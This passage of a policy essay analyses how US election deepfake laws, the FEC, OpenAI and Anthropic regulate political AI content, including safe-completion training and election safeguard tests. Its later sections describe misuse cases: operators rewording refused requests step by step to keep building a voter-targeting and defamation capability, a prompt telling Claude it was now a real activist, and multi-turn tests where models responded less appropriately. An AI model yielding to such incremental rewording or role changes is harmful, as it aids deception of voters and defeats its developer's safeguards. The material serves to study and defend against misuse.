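Hawaii's law required even less connection to harm. It banned distributing deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of hurting a candidate or changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026), and all campaigning aims to change how people vote. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the law down in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), another case brought by The Babylon Bee. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad response.

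A dispute in Montana shows how such a law works in an ordinary local campaign. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who began investigating. In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, a former legislator. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the ruling lets them use AI-generated advertisements in this election. The commissioner had by then said he would dismiss the complaints, but the committee had spent months under threat of a penalty over the flyers.

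The flyers could have misled voters into believing that a candidate had posed with a flag she never held. But the committee could legally have made much the same insinuation by printing the flag beside her photograph.

Minnesota's election deepfake law, which has a different structure, remains in force. It covers distributing realistic fakes shortly before an election, without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in September 2024. A federal appeals court refused to block it in August 2025, because Kohls's labelled parodies didn't appear to fall under the law and Franson had waited too long to sue. X Corp. has also challenged the law, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports the attorney general's argument that X still hasn't shown a credible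 threat of prosecution. No court has ruled that the law is compatible with free speech, so its survival doesn't show that its wording is better than California's.

### The Federal Election Commission's approach

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, took the opposite approach from the states. The advocacy group Public Citizen had asked it to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. In September 2024 the FEC declined and instead issued an interpretation of an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. It said the ban applies whatever technology someone uses, so the same rule governs a forged letter and a cloned voice.

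This is an effect rule with no loophole for cheap fakes, but Congress made it very narrow. One part covers candidates and their agents who falsely claim to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way. The other covers people who pretend to act for a candidate in order to raise money. An independent group that makes a fake video of a senator insulting veterans isn't a candidate's agent and may not be raising money, so it probably breaks neither part, even though the rule's wording is technology-neutral.

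### Why consent works for one harm and not for the other

Publishing a fake nude wrongs one identifiable person, and the wrong is complete once others can see the picture, even if nobody believes it or acts on it. The person depicted can say whether she agreed, and her answer doesn't depend on her politics or the publisher's. She can also testify to her distress if prosecutors need to prove harm.

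A fake speech by a candidate affects an election only if viewers believe it and some of them vote differently as a result. Because people vote in secret and for many reasons, even a losing candidate usually can't show that a particular clip caused her defeat. A law that applies before polling day has to rely on a prediction of a clip's effect.

Legislators could try to avoid this difficulty by using consent in election laws too, as Minnesota partly does. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in court, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, though Mendez's order records its concession that the statute "sweeps more broadly". There is something in the comparison, since putting false words in a person's mouth wrongs her even if no vote changes. But Harris didn't consent to Kohls's parody either, and politicians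 rarely consent to mockery. A consent rule would give them a veto over it. Few people would miss realistic fake nudes if private individuals could veto them, but satire of politicians is speech that a democracy has good reason to protect. (AI developers, whom the First Amendment doesn't bind, can write broader election rules for their own models.)

Lies about how to vote are an exception. If a recording says the polls close at five when they close at eight, anyone can check the claim, and we can describe the harm to a voter who believes it without guessing at her politics. This is why Mendez singled out such lies as something California might ban. Enforcement can still fail. A political consultant admitted commissioning the Biden robocalls, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the New Hampshire primary wasn't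 a real election because the national party hadn't sanctioned it.

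## OpenAI's usage policies between categories and outcomes

OpenAI first let outside developers use its GPT-3 language model in June 2020, through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). It reviewed their applications before launch and published guidelines on what it would approve. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers' rules, compares guidelines like these to the rules at public libraries with 3D printers, some of which forbid printing ghost guns, sex toys and swastikas. While a librarian can inspect the finished object, OpenAI has to guess from the text what the customer will do with it, and the company has changed its method several times.

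### Tweet generators and other banned applications

The changelog on OpenAI's policy page begins on 26 February 2021, when the company "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". This was a process rule, so it prohibited a tool that wrote tweets about gardening as well as one that wrote tweets about a fake vaccine scare.

Developers soon asked what the ban covered. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer described a tool that, like Grammarly, polishes what a user has already typed. The reply was that this probably didn't violate the intent of the rule, because OpenAI was worried about endless misinformation and this tool required users to supply the initial text. In *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, another developer pointed out that OpenAI encouraged apps that helped people write articles but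 disapproved of apps that wrote much of a YouTube video's script. OpenAI replied that script-writing was fine if a human stayed involved. Both answers depended on how much a person contributed to the text, not on the type of application.

Chatbots caused a longer argument. OpenAI allowed only those with a clear business purpose or value to the user, to reduce the risk that they would misinform, distress or incite people. A game developer objected in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that a game character can't misinform anyone about anything important, and that a policy change had barred the product halfway through development. The developer also suspected that OpenAI banned "non-platonic" conversation to avoid bad publicity. That may be right, but another participant had built a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters and found that it defended racist slurs. To allow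 only harmless chatbots, OpenAI would have needed someone to test each one.

In November 2021 OpenAI ended its waiting list for the API and published nine categories of prohibited content. Some named a harm, such as harassment or deception. The political category was much wider and covered any content "attempting to influence the political process", whether true or false. OpenAI (2021) said it also banned adult content broadly because its system couldn't yet reliably tell harmful use from acceptable use. It intended to allow acceptable use in some categories as the system improved.

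Schauer and Zeckhauser would accept that as a reason for banning innocent acts, since the banned act is easier to identify than the harm. The same reasoning implies that the ban should end once OpenAI can tell the cases apart. The February 2023 policies still had a general ban on adult content. The October 2025 and November 2026 versions do not, but they prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors. OpenAI has kept the ban on political campaigning but narrowed it.

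OpenAI also required labels based on how content was made. Its *Sharing & Publication Policy* required anyone who published a book written partly with GPT-3 to disclose the AI's role so clearly that no reader could miss it. People who posted the model's output on social media had to check each item manually and label it. Under the EU's rules, human review can remove the need for a label, but OpenAI required the label in addition to human review and attribution to a named person or company.

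### The "outcomes-based approach" of 2022

OpenAI designed its rules and monitoring around risks it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. But by March 2022, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

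One safeguard had been a cap on the length of the model's output. Past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI expected long text to be the danger. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk, which gives some belated support to its ban on tweet generators. The cap also shows how a process rule can fail by targeting something that is easy to check but turns out to have little to do with the harm.

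In June 2022 OpenAI sorted its rules into categories of application, each with its own requirements. On 25 October, according to the changelog, it "moved to an outcomes-based approach" and stopped making developers wait for approval. To register, developers submitted a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. They could then launch immediately, as long as their app complied with the policies and sent OpenAI an ID for each end user. Two weeks later OpenAI dropped registration too, and relied on automated and manual monitoring.

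OpenAI clearly changed when it checked compliance. Before, it had judged proposals for apps, and now it looked at how people used them. OpenAI later explained that it had approved the overwhelming majority of apps anyway and that its monitoring had improved. The phrase "outcomes-based" suggests that it had also replaced rules about process with rules about effects, but that is less clear.

Developers in *New Open AI App Review Process* liked the speed, but one worried about spending months on an app and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Advance approval is slow, but it tells developers before launch whether their app complies.

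The February 2023 version still contained many rules against whole categories of use. Its bans on "fraudulent or deceptive activity" and on activity with a high risk of economic harm were rules about effects. But the same list also prohibited political campaigning, lobbying and dating apps, so a dating app would have broken the policy even if it worked perfectly and made its users happy.

### How much campaigning is too much?

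Kim Malfacini, of OpenAI's trust and safety team, soon explained the ban on campaigning to the *New York Times*, saying that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". OpenAI then changed its rules to prohibit "generating high volumes of campaign materials". *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products* quotes the interview and asks what counts as scale. Most political fundraising emails come from firms that work for dozens of campaigns, so a modest amount of text per candidate could add up to an enormous amount per account. *Clarification* also points out that the separate publication policy still banned publishing anything related to political campaigns.

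*OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how OpenAI split its policy in January 2024 into rules for everyone, rules for developers and rules for its GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT. The campaigning clause now mentioned materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". During that year's presidential race, a political action committee supporting the Democrat Dean Phillips used OpenAI's model to build a clone of him that talked to voters. OpenAI banned the developer's account, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). OpenAI could ban the account without showing that the clone had fooled anyone or misstated Phillips's views.

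OpenAI also applied the clause to people who weren't campaigning. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reprints a warning that OpenAI sent when the model was generating speeches for the research. In the email, OpenAI told the recipient's organisation to stop immediately and threatened further action, including suspension, if it hadn't fixed the problem within three days. OpenAI had apparently judged the speeches by their text, which looks much the same whether a speech is written for a study or for a candidate.

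In October 2025 OpenAI merged its lists into one policy for all its products. The clause is now short and bans "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (discouraging people from voting). OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* gives the detail, defining campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

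A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polling, plan events, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, texts or robocalls at scale, decide which voter gets which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. Human review before sending doesn't make individualised messages acceptable. The restrictions apply to every user, not only official campaigns.

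This is a process rule, but a more sensible one than a ban on everything political. The researchers' speeches would probably be fine under it, while the Phillips clone would still be out. OpenAI can also see some of what it needs to check, such as how many messages an account produces and whether the account has connected the model to a mailing tool. (Anthropic draws the line on campaign content differently.)

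Several cases remain unclear. OpenAI gives no number for "scaled", so the question about fundraising firms still has no exact answer. A campaign that translates its leaflet accurately into Spanish is adapting a mass message, which the article forbids, but might also be improving accessibility, which it permits. A prompt also often doesn't show whether a campaign is involved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reviews prompts that test whether models will break the policy, and classes a request for talking points in favour of a political policy as borderline, partly because nothing in it shows that a campaign would use them.

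OpenAI's stated purpose, to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI", is also rather thin. It is a reason for delay, but it doesn't explain what would go wrong if a school board candidate sent 5,000 accurate emails. The article does list specific wrongs, including fake endorsements, fake voter letters and deceptive synthetic media, but OpenAI's general ban on deceit would cover most of those even without a rule on campaigning.

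### What a reviewer would need to know

The current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes to the rules on young people, high-stakes uses, national security, training rival models and companies that resell access. The wording on campaigning and likeness is the same as in October 2025.

The clauses ask for quite different kinds of evidence:

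| Clause | Kind of rule | What a reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Process | Whether the messages promote or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure, and whether the user produces or sends them at scale |
| Lobbying | Process | Whom the text is for and whether the user wants to influence official decisions |
| Using outputs to train a substitute for OpenAI's models | Process | What the user does with the outputs elsewhere, and whether the new model is a substitute |
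| Harassment | Effect | Who receives the messages, what came before them and whether they are unwelcome |
| Fraud and scams | Effect | Which claims are false and what somebody could lose by believing them |
| Likeness | Mixed, with a consent condition | Who the person is, whether they agreed and whether the result could pass as authentic |
| Automating high-stakes actions without human review | Mixed | Whether a human checks the action, and whether it materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to services |

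Process rules can be harder to check than other rules. OpenAI can count campaign emails on its own servers, but it can't see a customer feeding saved answers into another model. The help article on campaigning also doesn't define lobbying, so it's hard to say whether a patient is lobbying when she asks ChatGPT to improve a letter to her senator about drug prices.

The effect rules mostly depend on facts outside the conversation. Twenty polite reminders about an unpaid invoice are ordinary business if the debt is real, part of a scam if it isn't, and possibly harassment if the recipient paid months ago. The text could be identical in all three cases. A reviewer with the account's history might notice the same invoice going to hundreds of strangers, but probably couldn't tell whether a particular customer had paid.

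The clause on training rival models is the policy's clearest process rule. OpenAI justifies it by saying that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. That is a real concern, but the clause would also apply to a competitor with better safeguards, and it protects OpenAI's business. By contrast, the policy bans child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", so how the material was made makes no difference.

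OpenAI has two ways to excuse harmless cases. Users can appeal a decision, and OpenAI may grant a specific partner an exception to some of the rules for an approved use. Its example is national security work. This is the easy repair Schauer described, in which an official lets the guide dog past the sign. However, a government agency could negotiate an exception much more easily than the school board candidate could.

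### Public figures, opt-outs and Sora

OpenAI's rules on imitating people have shifted between requiring consent and requiring labels. In February 2023, OpenAI required any product that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or carry a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". It exempted chatbots that depicted historical public figures. A labelled chatbot could therefore imitate a living senator without the senator's consent.

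OpenAI's image generators were stricter. DALL-E 3, released in 2023, was supposed to decline requests for public figures by name, which ruled out satire and flattering portraits as well as fakes. OpenAI relaxed this rule in March 2025, when it built image generation into its GPT-4o model. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, said it was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Users could now generate images of adult public figures, and anyone who objected to being depicted could ask to opt out. OpenAI also stopped treating some requests as offensive in themselves, such as making a person in a picture look heavier.

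The change fixed much of the over-inclusion, so a cartoonist could draw a president again. But an opt-out list allows depictions of anyone who hasn't objected, so it works best for people with staff to watch for new products and send in the form. It's also a strange way to prevent real-world harm, because a politician can use it to block a harmless caricature, while someone who has never heard of the list has to rely on other safeguards against a convincing fake.

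OpenAI began with something closer to the opposite rule for Sora, its video app. When the second version launched on 30 September 2025, living people were supposed to appear only if they had opted in by recording themselves for a feature called "cameo". Videos of historical figures did not require permission. Users soon made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his estate complained. In mid-October OpenAI paused videos of King and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block those figures' likenesses.

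Sora had also produced the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who was alive and hadn't opted in. He took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and in a joint statement on 20 October OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI already had the right rule for Cranston but had failed to enforce it, whereas in King's case the app had worked as designed and the rule itself was the problem.

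The usage policy that took effect nine days later bans using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This clause works well for a Cranston video that viewers could take for real, but badly for the King videos, because few people would think that an absurd clip was genuine footage of a man who died in 1968. Such a clip would have upset his family even with "AI-generated" across the screen. The clause also doesn't specify who can consent for the dead.

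The same policy handles intimate images better. OpenAI bans non-consensual intimate content in a separate clause that applies even when nobody is confused about authenticity, so labeling the content doesn't exempt it. As with the laws on intimate images, the depicted person's objection is enough. OpenAI could have written a third clause for degrading videos of people who are dead or who never agreed to appear, but it would have had to decide how much mockery a public figure must put up with. Letting estates decide avoids that judgment, but it gives them a veto over satire and possibly over serious historical work.

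The opt-out approach to images also doesn't quite match the likeness clause. The opt-out approach lets a user generate a photorealistic image of a senator who hasn't objected, but the likeness clause bars the user from using it without her consent if it could pass as authentic. The user can comply with both by adding a clear caption, but somebody could crop it out later, when OpenAI is no longer involved.

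### Training a model to judge its own answer

Usage policies tell people what they may do, but OpenAI also has to train its models to respond to requests that might violate those policies. Earlier models learned to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a new method, announced by OpenAI in August 2025, that focuses training on whether the answer is safe.

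OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the problem with two questions put to o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. Both asked for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the other, which was phrased a little more suspiciously. The paper points out that someone asking for these details might be preparing a firework display or building explosives. The model had put too much weight on how innocent the user sounded.

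The new training has two stages. The model first learns from examples, which give it three ways to respond: answer fully if the request is harmless, give only general guidance if the subject is restricted, or decline and suggest something safer. It then practises, and two other models score each answer between 0 and 1. One scores safety, *s*, by comparing the answer with OpenAI's written policy, so that a serious violation gets 0 and a borderline one gets something in between. The other scores helpfulness, *h*. The reward is their product:

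*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores show how this works. A complete but dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General advice that points the user to a licensed professional might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Because the helpfulness score also counts useful alternatives and well-explained refusals, the reward favors these over a curt refusal.

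OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. For illicit behaviour, the test used to be whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but it is now whether the answer would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model may therefore describe common car-theft methods in broad terms but not give a working procedure. Intent still matters. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

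### What the comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models had the same design and differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were models OpenAI had released, and they also differed in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each, and an AI grader scored the answers.

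GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on the rest. When the new models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

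Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each pair. They didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own idea of what was safe.

| Human judgment | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

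The share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking.

In the controlled pair, the AI grader's helpfulness score on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2, so a model could gain a whole point while still refusing. The score also leaves out every answer the grader classed as unsafe. o3's answer with the electrical details gave an honest firework technician exactly what she wanted, but it wouldn't have counted in o3's favour. GPT-5 withheld the numbers and suggested that she consult safety standards and the manufacturer's data, which is probably the right trade-off but is less useful to her.

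The human comparisons are more convincing because reviewers rated the helpfulness of all answers, including unsafe ones. They preferred the new models by a wide margin in both pairs. The controlled pair makes it unlikely that GPT-5's greater general ability explains the whole improvement.

### Answers and effects

Safe-completion training brings OpenAI closer to an effect rule, because the model's answer has to depend on what it would enable someone to do. But OpenAI evaluated the answers without tracking what users did with them. The safety score measures how well a text complies with a written policy, and the harm ratings are a model's estimates of how severe and how likely the consequences would be. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that classifying individual outputs was hard and that measuring their social impact across the whole API was even harder.

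The prediction is most useful when the text itself is dangerous. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a model can reasonably withhold the details without knowing who is asking. Partial help doesn't work for Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, because its text may contain nothing harmful to leave out.

The prompts in the experiments covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech and private information, and Yuan and colleagues report no separate results for election material or imitations of real people. The method may not transfer easily to campaigning, because OpenAI's rule there depends on scale. An email asking someone to vote for a candidate contains the same words whether one volunteer sends it to her neighbour or a firm sends it to a million people, so OpenAI has to look at the account to tell the two apart.

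## Anthropic's rules on political content

Anthropic used to ban more political content than OpenAI does now. Its usage policy that took effect on 6 June 2024 barred people from using Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, to ask for votes or donations, or to lobby officials. Anthropic narrowed these rules in September 2025 and again in its current policy, which it dates to 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections.

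### Why Anthropic dropped the ban on advocacy

The 2024 ban was a process rule, because it applied to political persuasion written with Claude whether or not the writing misled anyone. Read literally, it covered a student's essay in favour of votes at sixteen, and perhaps a resident's letter asking the council for a pedestrian crossing. The same policy separately banned false information about candidates and voting, so most of the additional content prohibited by the advocacy ban was honest.

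Such a ban can still make sense when honest and dishonest campaigning are hard to tell apart, which is how Schauer and Zeckhauser defend bans on innocent acts. Anthropic's own reason was uncertainty about how AI would be used and what risks it posed. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, Anthropic expected that year to bring uses of AI that developers hadn't anticipated. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) says the broad ban had seemed appropriate given the "unknown risks" of AI-generated content for democratic processes.

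By August 2025, users had told Anthropic that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The company decided to prohibit only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved voter and campaign targeting. It called the risks "still prominent", and so accepted that honest persuasion written by Claude might affect elections in ways nobody had measured. Its announcement cites the problems the ban caused and gives no evidence that such persuasion was safe. The trade is reasonable if those problems were serious, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in allowing more uses.

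### The end of the ban on targeting

Anthropic kept one process rule in its 2025 rewrite, a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign that used voters' individual profiles to send nurses a letter about hospital funding would have broken this rule, even if the letter was accurate.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that that ban has now gone too. The current policy still limits how a campaign can collect its data. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to monitor people's online activities or associations without their consent, so a campaign can't have Claude watch voters' posts without consent and choose messages to suit them. It also prohibits compiling personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without people's agreement, but only when the profiles serve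 another prohibited use. Targeting is no longer prohibited, so a campaign that works from the electoral roll or its own donor list is probably free to write a different letter to each person.

The case for dropping the ban is that campaigns have always talked to farmers about farming and nurses about hospitals, and an accurate letter on a subject a voter cares about doesn't wrong her. The argument against is that a model can write a separate message for every voter, so opponents and reporters have no common text to check. A candidate could promise landlords one thing and tenants the opposite. That would break the current rule against misleading information about policies, but a reviewer would have to see both letters to notice. OpenAI still bans individualised campaign messages, so the two companies now disagree on this.

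Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial operator that used Claude to build a platform for profiling and targeting Malaysian voters by constituency, using census and electoral data. The platform also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site. The fake accounts and the site would still be enough to break the policy after the change, but the targeting alone might not be.

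While removing one restriction, the company gathered several others into a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that these had been scattered across its rules on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and that the new section applies to both political and commercial deception. This is a sensible change. In Kenya, one person used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets praising a government minister, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Anthropic found that the same person used the same method to promote shops, which a rule limited to elections would not have covered.

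### Five requests under three policies

Suppose five people ask Claude for help:

- A candidate wants a speech that asks for votes and makes only true claims.
- A patients' group wants a letter urging a senator to support a bill, which it will sign in its own name.
- A campaign wants a script for an AI-generated video in which a governor endorses its candidate. The governor really does support him and has approved the video, and a notice on screen will say that it is AI-made.
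- Another campaign wants the same kind of video, also approved, but without the notice.
- Someone wants a leaflet that gives the wrong closing time for the polls.

| Request | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's speech | Banned as advocacy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lobbying letter | Banned as lobbying | Allowed | Allowed |
| Endorsement with a notice | Banned as advocacy | Allowed | Allowed |
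| Endorsement without a notice | Banned as advocacy | Unclear: depends on whether the video is designed to mislead voters | Probably banned as undisclosed synthetic media |
| False polling hours | Banned as false information | Banned as false information | Banned as false information |

The answers for September 2025 assume that nobody uses personal data to decide who gets which message.

The 2024 policy is the easiest to apply, since a reviewer only has to recognise advocacy or a false statement about voting, but it treats the honest candidate and the leaflet writer alike. The later versions separate them, but reviewers then have to answer harder questions about the speech. Suppose the candidate says her opponent "voted to cut pensions", when the bill slowed the growth of pensions. The current policy bans "false or misleading information" about candidates, parties and policies, and a strict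 reader could apply those words to a large share of ordinary campaign speeches. (A law this broad would be hard to defend in an American court, as California's was.) Anthropic presumably doesn't intend to suspend every speechwriter who exaggerates, but the wording doesn't specify how misleading a claim has to be.

In 2025, the main way the lobbying letter could break the rules was by making a demonstrably false claim. Anthropic now also bans hiding who sponsored a message meant to influence officials. If a drug company secretly paid for the patients' letter, the letter would break the current rules even if every word in it were true.

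The video without a notice is the hardest case. The governor's endorsement is real, so viewers are wrong only about whether she was filmed giving it. Until this year, Anthropic's rule against impersonation applied to people who acted "without consent or legal right", and the governor had consented. The current rule drops that phrase and instead exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The section on elections separately bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, and its examples include "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". The campaign could argue that the video doesn't falsely appear to come from the governor, since she approved it. But the example suggests that Anthropic considers the missing notice the problem.

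If the governor had never endorsed anyone, a "Made with AI" notice might not be enough, because viewers could still assume that she had commissioned the video. The current clause also lists "fabricated statements, endorsements", and it's unclear whether the words "not disclosed as synthetic" apply to those. If they do, the clause would allow an invented endorsement as long as it was labeled. The better reading is that they don't, because the clause is about content that falsely appears to come from someone.

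All three versions ban the leaflet with the wrong polling hours. Adding a line at the bottom saying that AI wrote it would not change that, because a voter who believes the leaflet would still turn up too late.

### Who or what is speaking

By 2026 Anthropic described its policy as one about "how" people use Claude, with no categorical ban on any industry. It still bans sexually explicit writing as a category, and several of its rules on deception still depend on how content is made.

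The clause on automated calls that conceal their artificial origin, for example, covers accurate messages too. A campaign that makes 50,000 automated calls giving the correct polling hours breaks the rule if the calls pose as a human volunteer. The policy leaves open whether a text message that doesn't mention automation "conceals" anything.

Anthropic also has a pure process rule, which requires any consumer-facing chatbot to tell users that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. The rule covers a shop's returns assistant as well as a campaign's chatbot. A campaign could therefore probably use Claude to run a chatbot that speaks for its candidate, as supporters of Dean Phillips did with OpenAI's model, provided the candidate approved and the chatbot was truthful and told voters it was an AI.

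Anthropic has dropped a different process rule for publishers. In 2024, it classed journalism that Claude generated automatically for publication as a high-risk use, which required disclosure and, in some cases, professional review. Rijo notes that such content is no longer on the high-risk list. Anthropic's rules therefore no longer require a newspaper to label accurate match reports written by Claude, though European law may still require it.

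Disclosure rules are attractive partly because they are easier to check than deception rules. A reviewer only has to read the message and look for the notice, without establishing the facts or predicting what an audience will believe.

The operations that Anthropic has exposed support this. In one, which Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style. They then told Claude, in Persian, that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. Anyone reading those instructions could see that the operators were hiding who was speaking, without knowing whether any claim in the conversations was true. The prompt for the Kenyan tweets also showed the concealment, because it asked for them to look spontaneous.

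Showing that content was false took more work. The Malaysian platform produced dossiers of allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Anthropic calls the allegations fabricated and reports, among other things, that Claude found nothing to corroborate them in its own research. That is decent evidence, but true allegations can also lack corroboration, especially when they concern something a politician has hidden.

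Disclosure is easy to check only when the reviewer can see the finished product. Anthropic often can't, because Claude produces text and code. Bernard (2026) notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the company offers no models that generate images, video or audio. In Bangladesh, one operator had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts to go with fake news stories, and Anthropic thinks the operator probably used them with another company's model. With the governor's video, Anthropic would see the script but not whether the campaign put the notice on screen. Even if the script doesn't mention a notice, the campaign may plan to add one later.

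### Classifiers and investigators

Anthropic checks for violations mainly through automated classifiers, which look for signs of them in conversations, and a threat intelligence team, which investigates coordinated abuse, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). For earlier elections, Anthropic also described changing prompts on Claude.ai, auditing customers' API use and, in extreme cases, suspending accounts.

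The investigators can use evidence that no single conversation contains. One operator ran about 70 news sites that looked independent and published articles under the names of invented journalists. Anthropic linked the sites through their shared infrastructure and saw signs of coordination when sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Read alone, one of these articles might have looked like ordinary partisan journalism. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so the full history of any one account would have shown only part of the operation. The Kenyan investigation began with a tip from OpenAI.

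Anthropic can also now act against a user on weaker grounds. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) referred to violations the company might "discover", and the 2024 and 2025 versions referred to violations it might "learn" of. Since November, Anthropic can act if it suspects that someone may have broken the rules, a change that Rijo highlights. It can warn users, or limit, suspend or terminate their access.

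Suspicion is a more realistic standard for rules about deception, because Anthropic will rarely be able to prove that a message misled anyone. It also makes Anthropic more likely to penalize honest users by mistake, so the milder penalties are important. Under the policy, an automatic block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a candidate whose speech sets off a filter isn't presumed to have done anything wrong.

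### The election tests

In April 2026, Anthropic published test results for two of its models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main test used 600 prompts. Half were harmful requests, such as attempts to get election misinformation, which the models were supposed to refuse. The other half were legitimate requests that the models were supposed to help with.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
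|---|---|---|
| 600 single prompts | 100% appropriate | 99.8% appropriate |
| Simulated influence operations over several turns | 94% appropriate | 90% appropriate |

Sonnet's score on the single prompts amounts to about one mistake in 600. The legitimate prompts included requests to create campaign content, which the 2024 policy would have barred users from making. Testing both legitimate and harmful prompts matters because a model that refused everything political would score perfectly on the harmful ones but be useless to a candidate who wants help with an honest speech.

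The models did worse when the simulated user worked towards a harmful goal step by step. Something similar happened in Malaysia, where Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused some requests. Anthropic says the operator then negotiated cleaner wording and kept building towards the same capability. Each reworded request probably looked more innocent than the operation as a whole. Anthropic notes that its released models also run with extra monitoring and standing instructions, so the 90% and 94% figures don't measure the whole system.

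The company also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation without a human prompting each step. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, but they would still have needed substantial human direction in a real operation.

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models, against its own policy. They measure whether a model recognises the requests the testers thought of. The ban on targeting was still in force at the time, so the tests can't show how well the November rules work.

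### How rare violations are

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%.

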